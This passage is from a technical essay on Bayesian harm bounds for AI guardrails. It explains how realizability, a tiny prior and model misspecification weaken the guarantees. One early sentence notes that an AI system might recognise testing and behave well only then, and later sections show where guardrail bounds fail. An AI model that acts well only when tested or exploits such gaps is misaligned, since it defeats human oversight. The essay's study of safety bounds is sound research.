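# Realizability and model misspecification as limits on Bayesian safety bounds

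## What does a Bayesian bound on harm assume about the world?

A Bayesian bound on harm is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's action will cause a specified kind of harm. To calculate it, a program keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a weight that depends on how well it fits the evidence, and checks what the hypotheses with more weight imply about the action. Some researchers want to use these bounds to prevent AI systems from taking any action whose bound is too high. The mathematical guarantee requires one hypothesis on the list to be exactly right. Computer scientists call this condition realizability, and its failure is known as misspecification among statisticians, most of whom assume that their models of real data are misspecified. It therefore matters how much of the guarantee remains when the condition fails.

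*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; also in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) works out two Bayesian bounds on harm in detail. The bounds are meant for a guardrail, a run-time check that rejects an action when the harm bound for that action, in that situation, exceeds a threshold. This would replace the current practice of testing an AI system on selected cases before release. As the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, such tests are spot checks. They can reveal a problem, but passing them proves little, because the conditions of use may differ from those of the test, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

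Bengio and his co-authors explain the idea with a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct one, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member with the correct theory may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the estimate of its most pessimistic member, its estimate of the danger is never too low. Bengio had made the same argument informally in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued that an AI should act only if no plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, since the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones. The argument is sound as long as the correct theory is among those considered.

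### Weighing hypotheses

A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic description of how the data, and harm, come about. (Bengio and his co-authors call this a "theory".) The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses to which the system gives nonzero probability before it sees any data, and that probability is the hypothesis's prior weight. In both bounds the class is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end.

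Suppose an AI system runs a pump whose safety valve may be sound, worn or cracked, and its class contains only these three hypotheses. Each run of the pump either sets off an alarm or does not, and ten runs have produced three alarms. The system is considering whether to go to full pressure, which could burst the tank.

| Hypothesis | Chance of an alarm in a run | Chance that full pressure bursts the tank | Prior weight | Likelihood | Posterior weight |
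|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.00048 | 0.27 |
| Worn | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00222 | 0.63 |
| Cracked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.00098 | 0.09 |

The likelihood is the probability of the observed sequence if the hypothesis is true. For Worn it is 0.3 three times over and 0.7 seven times over, all multiplied together. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

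$$P(i \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(z_{1:t})}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z_{1:t})}$$

Here $z_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ observations, $P_i$ gives the probabilities under hypothesis $i$, and the result is the posterior weight. After three alarms in ten observations, most of the weight has moved from Sound to Worn, and the weight on Cracked has hardly changed.

How fast the weights shift in the long run depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. This is the average loss in log-probability, per observation, from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. If the valve is really cracked, an alarm is a coin toss, and someone who predicts with Worn loses on average $0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.7) \approx 0.087$ per run. For Sound the figure is 0.51. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the logarithm of the posterior odds between the true hypothesis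 and a rival grows by exactly this amount per observation on average. Worn starts with three times the weight of Cracked, and $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so a cracked valve needs about 13 runs on average to wipe out that head start. (The divergence is not symmetric. Predicting with Cracked when the valve is worn costs 0.082 a run.)

### The two bounds

Averaging the probability of a burst at full pressure over the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives 5%. With a rejection threshold of 10%, the action would go ahead, even though it has a 40% chance of bursting the tank if the valve is cracked. Both bounds replace this average with the probability under a single hypothesis that is pessimistic but still plausible.

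Proposition 3.3 covers independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The bound is the probability of harm under the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. By the proposition, from some number of observations $N$ onwards, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the example, the products are 0.0003 for Sound, 0.013 for Worn and 0.037 for Cracked, so the bound is Cracked's 40%.

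With enough independent data, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so after some point $N$ it outweighs every rival. If a rival still has the largest product of weight and harm probability, its harm probability must be higher than the true one and is therefore a safe upper limit. But the proposition gives no value for $N$, and there is no guarantee before that point. Suppose the valve is cracked but the first six runs are quiet, which happens about once in 64 times with a cracked valve. The worn hypothesis then has the largest product, and the "bound" is 2% when the true probability of harm is 40%.

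Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independence. The data can come in sequence, each observation can depend on all earlier ones, and the agent's own actions can influence them. It also holds from the first observation. In exchange it requires two numbers: a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, and a fraction $\alpha$ that determines which hypotheses count as plausible. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. The plausible set contains those whose posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of themselves and all likelier ones. The proposition states that if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis $i^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every action and context $x_t$,

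$$P(H_t = 1 \mid z_{1:t}, i^*, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in \text{plausible set}} P(H_t = 1 \mid z_{1:t}, i, x_t)$$

where $H_t = 1$ means that harm occurs.

Let $\delta$ be 5%. If the valve is cracked, $\delta P(i^*)$ is 0.005, so $\alpha = 0.004$ is small enough. After the ten runs in the table, all three hypotheses are in the plausible set and the bound is 40%. After the six quiet runs, the weight of Cracked is 0.0044, just enough to stay in the set, so the sequential bound holds in a case where the independent-data bound failed. A bolder engineer might set $\alpha = 0.1$. Cracked would then drop out after the ten runs in the table and the maximum over the plausible set would fall to 2%, but the proposition would not apply, because its condition requires a $\delta$ above 1 with this $\alpha$.

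*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had introduced this plausible set for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. For each possible action, the system takes the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives, and it hands control back to the human with the remaining probability. The harm bound applies the same caution by taking the highest probability of harm that any plausible model gives.

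### How the proof of the sequential bound works

The proof has four steps, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The proof uses $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})$, the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight. $W_t$ is large when the evidence has left the true hypothesis with little weight, so the aim is to show that this rarely happens. $W_t$ is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

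Suppose again that the valve is cracked and that the hypothesis Cracked has prior weight 0.1, so that $W_0 = 10$. Averaged over the three hypotheses, the chance of an alarm in the next run is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. An alarm would raise the weight of Cracked to $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$ and lower $W$ to 4. A quiet run would reduce the weight to $0.05/0.8 = 0.0625$ and raise $W$ to 16. With a cracked valve the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of $W$ after the run is 10, the same as $W_0$.

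In general, for observations with separate possible values $z$ (and leaving out the dependence on earlier data to keep the formula readable),

$$E[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z} P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P(j \mid z_{1:t})\,P_j(z)}{P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})\,P_{i^*}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})} = W_t$$

where the outer sum runs over the observations that can occur if $i^*$ is true. The term $P_{i^*}(z)$ appears twice, for quite different reasons. In front of the fraction it is the frequency with which the world produces $z$. In the denominator it is the probability of $z$ under one of the hypotheses on the list, and it is there because Bayes' rule put it there. The two cancel. What remains on top is the total probability that the weighted mixture of hypotheses gives to observations that can really occur, and that is at most 1.

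The cancellation is the step in the proof that requires the truth to be in the class. Suppose the valve has a leaking seal, which none of the three hypotheses describes, and alarms occur in one run out of five. The expected inverse weight of Cracked after the next run is then $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 16 = 13.6$, up from 10. It also rises for Worn (from 3.33 to 3.49) and Sound (from 1.67 to 1.85). None of the three hypotheses has the protection that the theorem gives to a true one, so the rest of the proof does not apply.

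The next step is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a supermartingale that is never negative, the probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment fixed in advance, and *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) presents Ville's inequality as the sequential counterpart of Markov's. Ville's result is usually explained through betting, an interpretation that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces back to Ville himself. Bengio and colleagues treat $W_t$ as the price of a share that nobody could expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys at $W_0$ and sells if the price ever reaches $W_0/\delta$. If the price reached that level with probability above $\delta$, the investor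 would make money on average, which contradicts the supermartingale property.

Since $W_0 = 1/P(i^*)$, the inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. For a cracked valve and $\delta = 5\%$, the weight never falls below 0.005 in at least 95% of the histories that such a valve could produce. The bound is nearly tight. Bengio and his co-authors construct a class of two hypotheses that differ only in their forecast for the first observation, and in which the weight of the true hypothesis falls almost to this bound with probability $\delta$ and never recovers.

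The combined weight of any group of hypotheses is at most 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the plausible set. The true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least $\delta P(i^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$ by assumption, so it is always in the set. The maximum harm probability over the set is therefore at least the harm probability under the true hypothesis. This is true for every action, so the bound holds for all actions at once, including ones that an agent picks taking the guardrail into account.

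The bound also assumes that the prior weight of the truth is positive. If $P(i^*)$ were zero, $W_0$ would be infinite and no positive $\alpha$ could satisfy $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$. The prior does not otherwise have to be a good one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, proved the same two opening steps for any prior that gives nonzero mass everywhere. They stress that the resulting probabilities are frequentist, meaning that the truth is fixed and only the data are random. Likewise, the $1-\delta$ in the harm bound concerns how often the true process generates misleading data, not how confident the system is.

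The remaining assumption is countability, which the two proofs use differently. In the sequential proof it mostly makes positive weights possible. If the class contained every alarm rate between 0 and 1, with a smooth prior over them, each single rate would have probability zero. The supermartingale step would still work, because the ratio of prior to posterior makes sense for densities, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use. But the plausible set would not work, because it ranks individual hypotheses by weight. Countability matters more for independent data, where the proof relies on Joseph Doob's theorem that the posterior converges on the truth for almost every truth one might draw from the prior. In a countable class, "almost every" includes each hypothesis with positive weight, but in an uncountable class there can be exceptions, which Bengio and colleagues describe as delicate to identify.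 In theory the restriction is mild. Cohen and colleagues observe that computer programs are countable, so a class can contain every program and give shorter ones more weight.

Nobody can verify the condition $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$ without knowing which hypothesis is true, even though a guardrail can compute the maximum over the plausible set without that knowledge. Cohen and his co-authors say the designer will have to estimate $P(i^*)$, the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

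### What realizability demands

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines realizability as the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the environment that generates the observations. Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". A hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the data, so including it has the same effect as leaving it out.

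Assuming that the class contains the truth is demanding because each hypothesis has to be complete. In the setting that Bengio and his co-authors sketch, a hypothesis covers how the environment responds to actions, how the agent that collected the data behaves, and which outcomes are harmful. Two hypotheses can agree about everything the system will ever observe and still disagree about harm. In the paper's example, one hypothesis describes when harm *occurs* and another describes when the system's instruments *record* harm. As long as the instruments work, no data can separate the two, and their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. The sequential bound allows for such pairs, since a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both hypotheses in the plausible set, and the more pessimistic one then determines the bound. The independent-data bound rules them out by assuming that any two hypotheses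 differ in their predictions about the data. Under either bound, a class that describes the physics correctly but is wrong about harm does not contain the truth in the sense that the theorem needs.

Statisticians describe this with terms from a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues summarise in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). A problem is M-closed if the true data-generating model is one of the candidates, although nobody knows which. It is M-open if the analyst knows that the true model is not among the candidates and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power. Between the two is the M-complete case, where the analyst could describe the true model but works with simpler ones for convenience. Both harm bounds assume the M-closed case. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*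 (2017), so does most theory about averaging over models, even though the M-open case is more realistic in economics. The same survey reports an objection that also applies to guardrails. If the analyst knows that every candidate model is false, it is hard to say what a model's prior probability is the probability of.

Bengio's group states the realizability assumption in the 2024 paper, notes that the posterior may not converge if the prior gives the truth no weight, and tests the guardrails in a simulated game whose hypothesis class contains the truth by construction. The group's current work at the nonprofit LawZero still makes this assumption. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a system that approximates a Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world, and one of their formal requirements is that at least one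 model in the class is correct. Their safety theorem measures danger using the posterior itself, and they say it does not establish whether the posterior reflects the real hazards.

### A false class, a tiny prior and too little data

The 2026 paper lists three ways an honest posterior can be wrong: misspecification, insufficient data and a bad prior. They are easy to confuse because in each case an outside observer sees the system give a low probability to something that then happens, but their effects on the bound are very different.

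Too little data is the mildest of these problems for the sequential bound. Before the pump has run, with $\alpha = 0.004$, all three hypotheses are in the plausible set and the bound on a burst tank is 40%. If the valve is sound, that is far too pessimistic, and the system will block a harmless action until more runs remove Cracked from the plausible set. This makes the system less useful, but the bound still holds with probability $1-\delta$. A shortage of data is more serious for the independent-data bound, because its guarantee begins only at the unknown $N$.

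If the hypothesis class does not contain the truth, more data will not add it. The leaking-seal hypothesis is still missing after ten million runs, and the weights of Sound, Worn and Cracked still sum to 1. Lowering $\alpha$ only lets more of the listed hypotheses into the plausible set, so if a leaking seal makes a burst more likely than any of them implies, even the maximum over the whole list is too low to bound the true probability.

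The theorem still applies when the true hypothesis has a tiny prior, even though the system may behave for a long time as if that hypothesis were missing from its class. If Cracked had a prior weight of one in a million and the valve were cracked, Bayes' rule would need about 145 runs on average, instead of 13, to make Cracked as probable as Worn. The sequential bound would hold throughout, provided that the designer had set $\alpha$ below $\delta$ times one in a million, or 0.00000005 for a $\delta$ of 5%. With an $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail has to consider almost every hypothesis that the data have not nearly ruled out, and use the highest estimate of harm among them.

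## What if the true hypothesis starts with very little weight?

Three hypotheses can each have a substantial prior weight, but a class broad enough to contain the truth about a complicated world has to be enormous, and because the weights sum to 1, almost every member gets very little. In one common scheme, the designer writes each hypothesis as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another, and gives a string of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. (The lengths depend on the programming language, which is a known difficulty with such "universal" priors.) A hypothesis 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of plain text, then has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, or roughly $10^{-301}$. If that hypothesis is true and the designer tolerates a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.01, the condition $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$ requires an $\alpha$ just under $10^{-303}$.

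### Choosing α without knowing the truth

Nobody knows $P(i^*)$, so with this prior the designer has to guess how long the true hypothesis is, and a small error can void the guarantee. Suppose the designer guesses 1,000 bits and sets $\alpha$ just under the limit. The proposition bounds the failure probability at about $\alpha/P(i^*)$, which doubles with every additional bit in the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis takes 1,007 bits, an error of less than one character of text, the bound is 1.28, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

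If a designer ignored the condition and chose a more convenient value, say one in a million, the guarantee would no longer hold. The true hypothesis, at $10^{-301}$, would start outside the plausible set. It would enter only after the data had raised its weight by a factor of about $10^{295}$, and until then the guardrail would take its maximum over false hypotheses. The resulting bound might still be high enough, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

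If the designer accepts $10^{-303}$, the guardrail can rule out very little. In the earlier pump example, if the valve is worn, the hypothesis Cracked leaves the plausible set after about 54 runs on average with $\alpha = 0.004$, but only after about 8,500 with $\alpha = 10^{-303}$.

Hypotheses that the data cannot count against are the more serious problem. Even when nearly all the posterior weight is on the truth, the plausible set still includes any hypothesis with at least $10^{-303}$ of the total. A hypothesis can therefore add up to about 1,000 bits of exceptions to the true description and stay in the set, as long as the exceptions cover only situations that have not yet occurred, because it fits all the data as well as the truth does. For example, it might say that the tank bursts the first time anyone tries full pressure. For an untried action, the maximum over the set is then likely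 to be close to 1. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

The paper's simulated game shows both sides of the trade-off with a prior that gives the true hypothesis much more weight. An agent chooses among ten levers, whose rewards depend on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. All 1,024 possible lists have equal prior weight, so $P(i^*)$ is 1/1024 and the proposition guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than the proposition guarantees,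 but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, where underestimating harm matters more, the estimate was usually too low.

### A bound without a plausible set

Proposition 4.3 in the same paper does not use $\alpha$. Write $w_i$ for the current posterior weight of hypothesis $i$, and $h_i$ for the probability of harm that it implies for the action in question. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all actions,

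$$h_{i^*} \;\le\; \frac{\max_i \, w_i h_i}{\delta P(i^*)}$$

The bound on the true probability of harm follows from the result that the true hypothesis keeps a posterior weight of at least $\delta P(i^*)$. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by the true probability of harm makes the larger side the true hypothesis's posterior weight times its harm probability. This product cannot exceed the largest such product in the class, so dividing by $\delta P(i^*)$ gives the bound.

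This division can make the bound useless. After the ten runs of the pump, the largest product was 0.037, for Cracked. If the valve is cracked and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\delta P(i^*)$ is 0.005 and the upper limit on the probability of harm is 7.4. More data makes this worse, because as the weight of the truth approaches 1, the bound approaches the true probability of harm divided by $\delta P(i^*)$, which is 80 for a cracked valve. For a sound valve it is 3.3%, which is still informative, although the true probability is 0.1%. In the long run, the bound falls below 1 only if the true probability of harm is below $\delta P(i^*)$. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, that means below $10^{-303}$.

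Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the factor $1/(\delta P(i^*))$ can push the bound far above 1. They mention the bound partly because it requires approximating only the posterior, which is much easier than approximating the plausible set.

Could a cleverer proof get rid of $\delta P(i^*)$? In general it could not, as the two-hypothesis class mentioned earlier shows. Its observations are zeros and ones. The true hypothesis gives the first digit a probability $\delta$ of being 1, while its rival makes a 1 certain, and both treat every later digit as a fair coin toss. Let the truth have a prior weight of 0.01 and let $\delta$ be 5%. In 5% of histories the first digit is a 1, and the weight of the truth drops to

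$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.0005$$

which is almost exactly $\delta P(i^*)$. No later digit favours either hypothesis, so the weight stays there for ever. An engineer who had set $\alpha$ at 0.0006, barely above the limit, would lose the true hypothesis permanently in those 5% of histories. If the rival's harm probability is lower than the true one, the harm bound is then too low for good. Any improvement has to come from an additional assumption, for example that the data keep distinguishing between the hypotheses.

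### Prior weight in an uncountable class

So far, the true hypothesis has had positive prior weight, however small. In an uncountable class with a smooth prior, no single hypothesis has positive weight, so statisticians instead require every neighbourhood of the truth to have positive prior probability. They call the posterior consistent if its weight on every such neighbourhood tends to 1 as the data accumulate. Positive prior weight near the truth is enough for consistency when each observation has only finitely many possible values.

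With infinitely many possible values, the main general result is Doob's theorem, which the independent-data bound relies on. The hypotheses that are exceptions to the theorem have a total prior probability of zero. This guarantee is weak in an uncountable class, where each individual hypothesis has prior probability zero and so might be an exception.

Critics point out that Doob's theorem holds even for a prior that puts all its weight on a single hypothesis, although the posterior then fails if any other hypothesis is true. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) replies that this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior guarantees consistency for a very large set of possible truths. It concedes that when a hypothesis has infinitely many parameters, the set of truths for which consistency fails can also be very large, even for a prior that looks sensible. The theorem also assumes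 identically distributed data. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example where the analogous result fails for independent observations whose distributions change.

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, describes an exceptional set with a single member. A device emits numbers spread evenly between 0 and $2/\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown setting between 1 and 2, except that at exactly $\theta = 1$ the numbers lie between 0 and 1. If the setting really is 1, no number ever exceeds 1, and settings slightly below 2 fit this almost perfectly. A uniform prior gives those settings positive weight as a group but gives the exact value 1 none, so the estimate of $\theta$ converges to 2, at the opposite end of the range. Putting any positive weight on the exact value 1 corrects this. The forecasts of the next number are excellent throughout, so someone who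 checked only the forecasts would not notice the error. If the device's danger depended on $\theta$, the estimate of that danger could be badly wrong.

A much more general failure is possible when observations can take infinitely many values. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman proved that for any true distribution of this kind and any false one, some prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth but produces a posterior that converges on the false distribution. Freedman explained that any finite set of data covers only finitely many of the possible values, so conclusions about the rest depend on the prior. A prior with strong assumptions about rare values can therefore keep the posterior wrong no matter how much data arrives.

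*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) explains a simple construction from Freedman's 1965 sequel. The observations are whole numbers, and every whole number has some chance of occurring. Half the prior weight goes to a single false distribution $Q$, under which every number is also possible. The other half goes to distributions that each exclude at least one number. One of them might match the truth almost exactly except that it excludes 1,000,000, so the prior puts weight arbitrarily close to the truth. But 1,000,000 eventually occurs, and the likelihood of that hypothesis drops to zero. With a suitable prior, the data eliminate all the close approximations this way, and $Q$ ends up with all the weight, however poorly it describes the data.

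Freedman also proved in the 1965 paper that the posterior is inconsistent for most combinations of truth and prior, in a topological sense of "most". Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems of this kind. Kleijn thinks the result justifies only the weaker conclusion that consistency needs some further condition on the prior.

### Inconsistent priors that people might actually use

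Bayesians could reply that nobody would choose a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, therefore examined a prior that a practising statistician had proposed for the everyday problem of estimating a quantity $\theta$ from repeated measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for $\theta$ is a normal distribution. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of choosing a distribution at random. Here it is centred on the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

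In the counterexample, the true error distribution has a main peak at zero and a smaller peak on either side. As the data accumulate, the Bayesian estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values, equally far above and below the true one. The plain average of the measurements would have converged on the true value.

This happens because the posterior ends up treating the errors as if they really had a Cauchy distribution. Diaconis and Freedman explain the consequence with a simplified case in which each error is either $+a$ or $-a$. Under the Cauchy distribution, a candidate value $\theta$ has an average penalty per measurement of

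$$H(\theta) = E\left[\ln\left(1 + (X-\theta)^2\right)\right]$$

where $X$ is a measurement and the true value is 0. With $a = 2$, the penalty is 1.61 at the true value but only 1.39 at $\theta = \pm 1.73$, because a value close to one cluster of measurements gains more from that cluster than it loses on the other. The difference of 0.22 accrues with every measurement, so more data makes the posterior more confident in a wrong value. If the error distribution has a single peak and falls away steadily on both sides, the posterior is consistent. Their broader conclusion is that in problems with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

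Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes an even simpler mistake, after coming across a version of it as a reviewer. An analyst has a guess at the distribution of some data but is unsure how much to trust it, so they use a Dirichlet process centred on the guess. One parameter expresses confidence in the guess, and the analyst puts a prior on it so that the data can determine its value. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process always produce repeated values eventually, but continuous data contain no repeats. Within the model, the absence of repeats is evidence for high confidence in the guess, whether or not the guess is any good. The tail of the prior on that parameter determines whether the analyst ever learns the true distribution, which few analysts would expect. If the prior is exponential with mean 1, the posterior converges on a mixture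 of about 68% truth and 32% guess. It converges on the guess under a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavier tail, and on the truth under a half-normal prior, which has a lighter one.

Adding hypotheses does not reliably help either. Adding a point weight on the exact truth fixed the problem with Schwartz's device, but Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that mixing a point weight on one distribution into a consistent prior can make the posterior inconsistent.

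### Schwartz's condition

Schwartz's 1965 paper also gives two conditions that together restore consistency. First, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than $\varepsilon$ must have positive total prior weight. Second, some statistical test must separate the truth from all hypotheses outside the neighbourhood in question, with error rates that go to zero uniformly. The device with the unknown setting fails the second condition, because no test can separate $\theta = 1$ from every setting just below 2.

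The proof compares two rates. Relative to the likelihood of the truth, the average likelihood of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ after $n$ observations, for some rate $r$ that depends on the test. Hypotheses within $\varepsilon$ of the truth lose less than $\varepsilon$ per observation on average, so their likelihood shrinks no faster than about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $r$, the posterior weight outside the neighbourhood is eventually at most

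$$\frac{\text{prior weight outside the neighbourhood}}{\text{prior weight within } \varepsilon \text{ of the truth}} \; e^{-(r-\varepsilon)n}$$

and this goes to zero. The denominator plays the part that $P(i^*)$ plays in a countable class. If it is tiny, the posterior still converges, but only after enough observations to make up for it.

The condition excludes Freedman's construction because a hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that really happens has an infinite KL divergence from the truth. This is true even of the hypothesis that excludes only the number 1,000,000, which is close to the truth by ordinary measures. Linero's example fails the condition for a related reason, since a Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions and the true one is continuous. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives an example with data from an interval of known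 width and unknown position, where even the smallest shift makes the KL divergence infinite but the posterior is still consistent. One can also change the updating rule instead of the prior. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) does this for the Diaconis–Freedman example by capping the penalty for departing from the prior, so that enough data can always outweigh it.

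Schwartz's theorem is less useful for bounding harm than Proposition 4.5. It describes only the limit, where the posterior's weight concentrates near the true hypothesis instead of on it. This concentration helps only if hypotheses near the true one also give nearly the true probability of harm.

### When a slightly wrong prior costs little

There are also reassuring results about imperfect priors. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied systems that make a short series of decisions, such as a news site that recommends a few articles to each new visitor. Nature draws each visitor's tastes from a true prior, and the system works with a slightly different one. It chooses by Thompson sampling: at each step it draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be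 best if that hypothesis were true. Compared with the same system using the true prior, the expected loss of reward is at most

$$2H^2 \varepsilon B$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions, $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

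To prove this, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the two posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average at every step. The chance that the wrong prior changes any decision in the series is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$, and the loss from a changed series is at most $HB$. With ten recommendations, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and at most one click per recommendation, the loss is at most 0.2 clicks. For some priors the loss grows in proportion to $H^2\varepsilon$, so the bound cannot be much tighter in general.

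This is reassuring for a news site, but not when rare catastrophes are possible, because the loss is an average over all possible scenarios. If the system's prior leaves out a scenario with a true probability of 0.001, that omission alone can account for the whole $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, and the theorem sets no useful limit on how badly the system behaves in that scenario. The bound also grows with $B$, so if a catastrophe counts as a loss of a million clicks, the bound rises from 0.2 to 200,000.

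The theorem also requires that a small change in the posterior cause only a small change in the probabilities of the actions. Simchowitz and colleagues mention a rule that fails this requirement because it always takes a certain action if the prior gives any weight to a hypothesis under which that action is best. The guardrail is similarly abrupt, since it can permit a previously forbidden action when the weight of one alarming hypothesis falls from just above the cut-off to just below it.

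Simchowitz and colleagues note that a "grain of truth" is enough over a very long series of decisions, since a Bayesian system should eventually learn to act optimally from any positive weight on the truth. This assumes that the system survives its early mistakes. The guardrail faces a single fixed world, so the "true prior" puts all its weight on $i^*$, and its total variation distance from the designer's prior is $1 - P(i^*)$. For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits this distance is almost 1, too large for the designer's prior to count as slightly wrong in the sense Simchowitz and colleagues use. The limit on the loss is then about $2H^2B$, which is more than the system could lose in $H$ decisions.

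## Where does the posterior go when every hypothesis is false?

No choice of prior weights can help if the hypothesis class does not contain the truth. Suppose a pump with a leaking seal triggers an alarm in 20% of runs, while the rate is 10%, 30% and 50% under the hypotheses Sound, Worn and Cracked. Bayes' rule still reweights the three as if one of them were true, and with enough data nearly all the weight ends up on one.

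### The least bad hypothesis

Which one it is follows from a short calculation. For two hypotheses $i$ and $j$ and $n$ independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(i \mid z_{1:n})}{P(j \mid z_{1:n})} = \ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} + \sum_{s=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P_i(z_s)}{P_j(z_s)}$$

Each observation adds one term to the sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the real process, $P_0$. That expected value is a difference between two KL divergences:

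$$E_0\left[\ln\frac{P_i(z)}{P_j(z)}\right] = D_j - D_i, \qquad \text{where } D_i = E_0\left[\ln\frac{P_0(z)}{P_i(z)}\right]$$

The real probability $P_0(z)$ appears in both divergences and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the weights depend on the difference even though nobody knows $P_0$. After $n$ observations the odds are roughly the prior odds times $e^{n(D_j - D_i)}$. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (Giordano, 2025) derives the same formula for two models with equal priors. If hypothesis $i$ is true, $D_i$ is zero and the log odds grow by $D_j$ per observation, as in the earlier cracked valve case. But the derivation also holds if every divergence in the class is positive.

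The pseudo-true hypothesis is the member of a misspecified class with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. If a finite class has only one such member, its odds against every rival grow exponentially, so its weight tends to 1. For the leaking seal, the divergences are 0.044 for Sound, 0.026 for Worn and 0.193 for Cracked, so Worn is pseudo-true. Its log-odds against Sound rise by an average of only 0.019 per run. Sound starts with twice the weight of Worn, so Worn needs about 37 runs on average to catch up. After 10,000 runs, Worn is ahead in all but about 3 histories in 10,000.

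Updating makes the forecasts worse. Before the first run, the prior-weighted average of the three hypotheses gives a 20% chance of an alarm, which is exactly right for a leaking seal. In the long run, the forecast becomes Worn's 30%. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on its own predictions, so it doesn't take into account that the hypotheses' errors cancel when they are averaged.

### What the general theorems require

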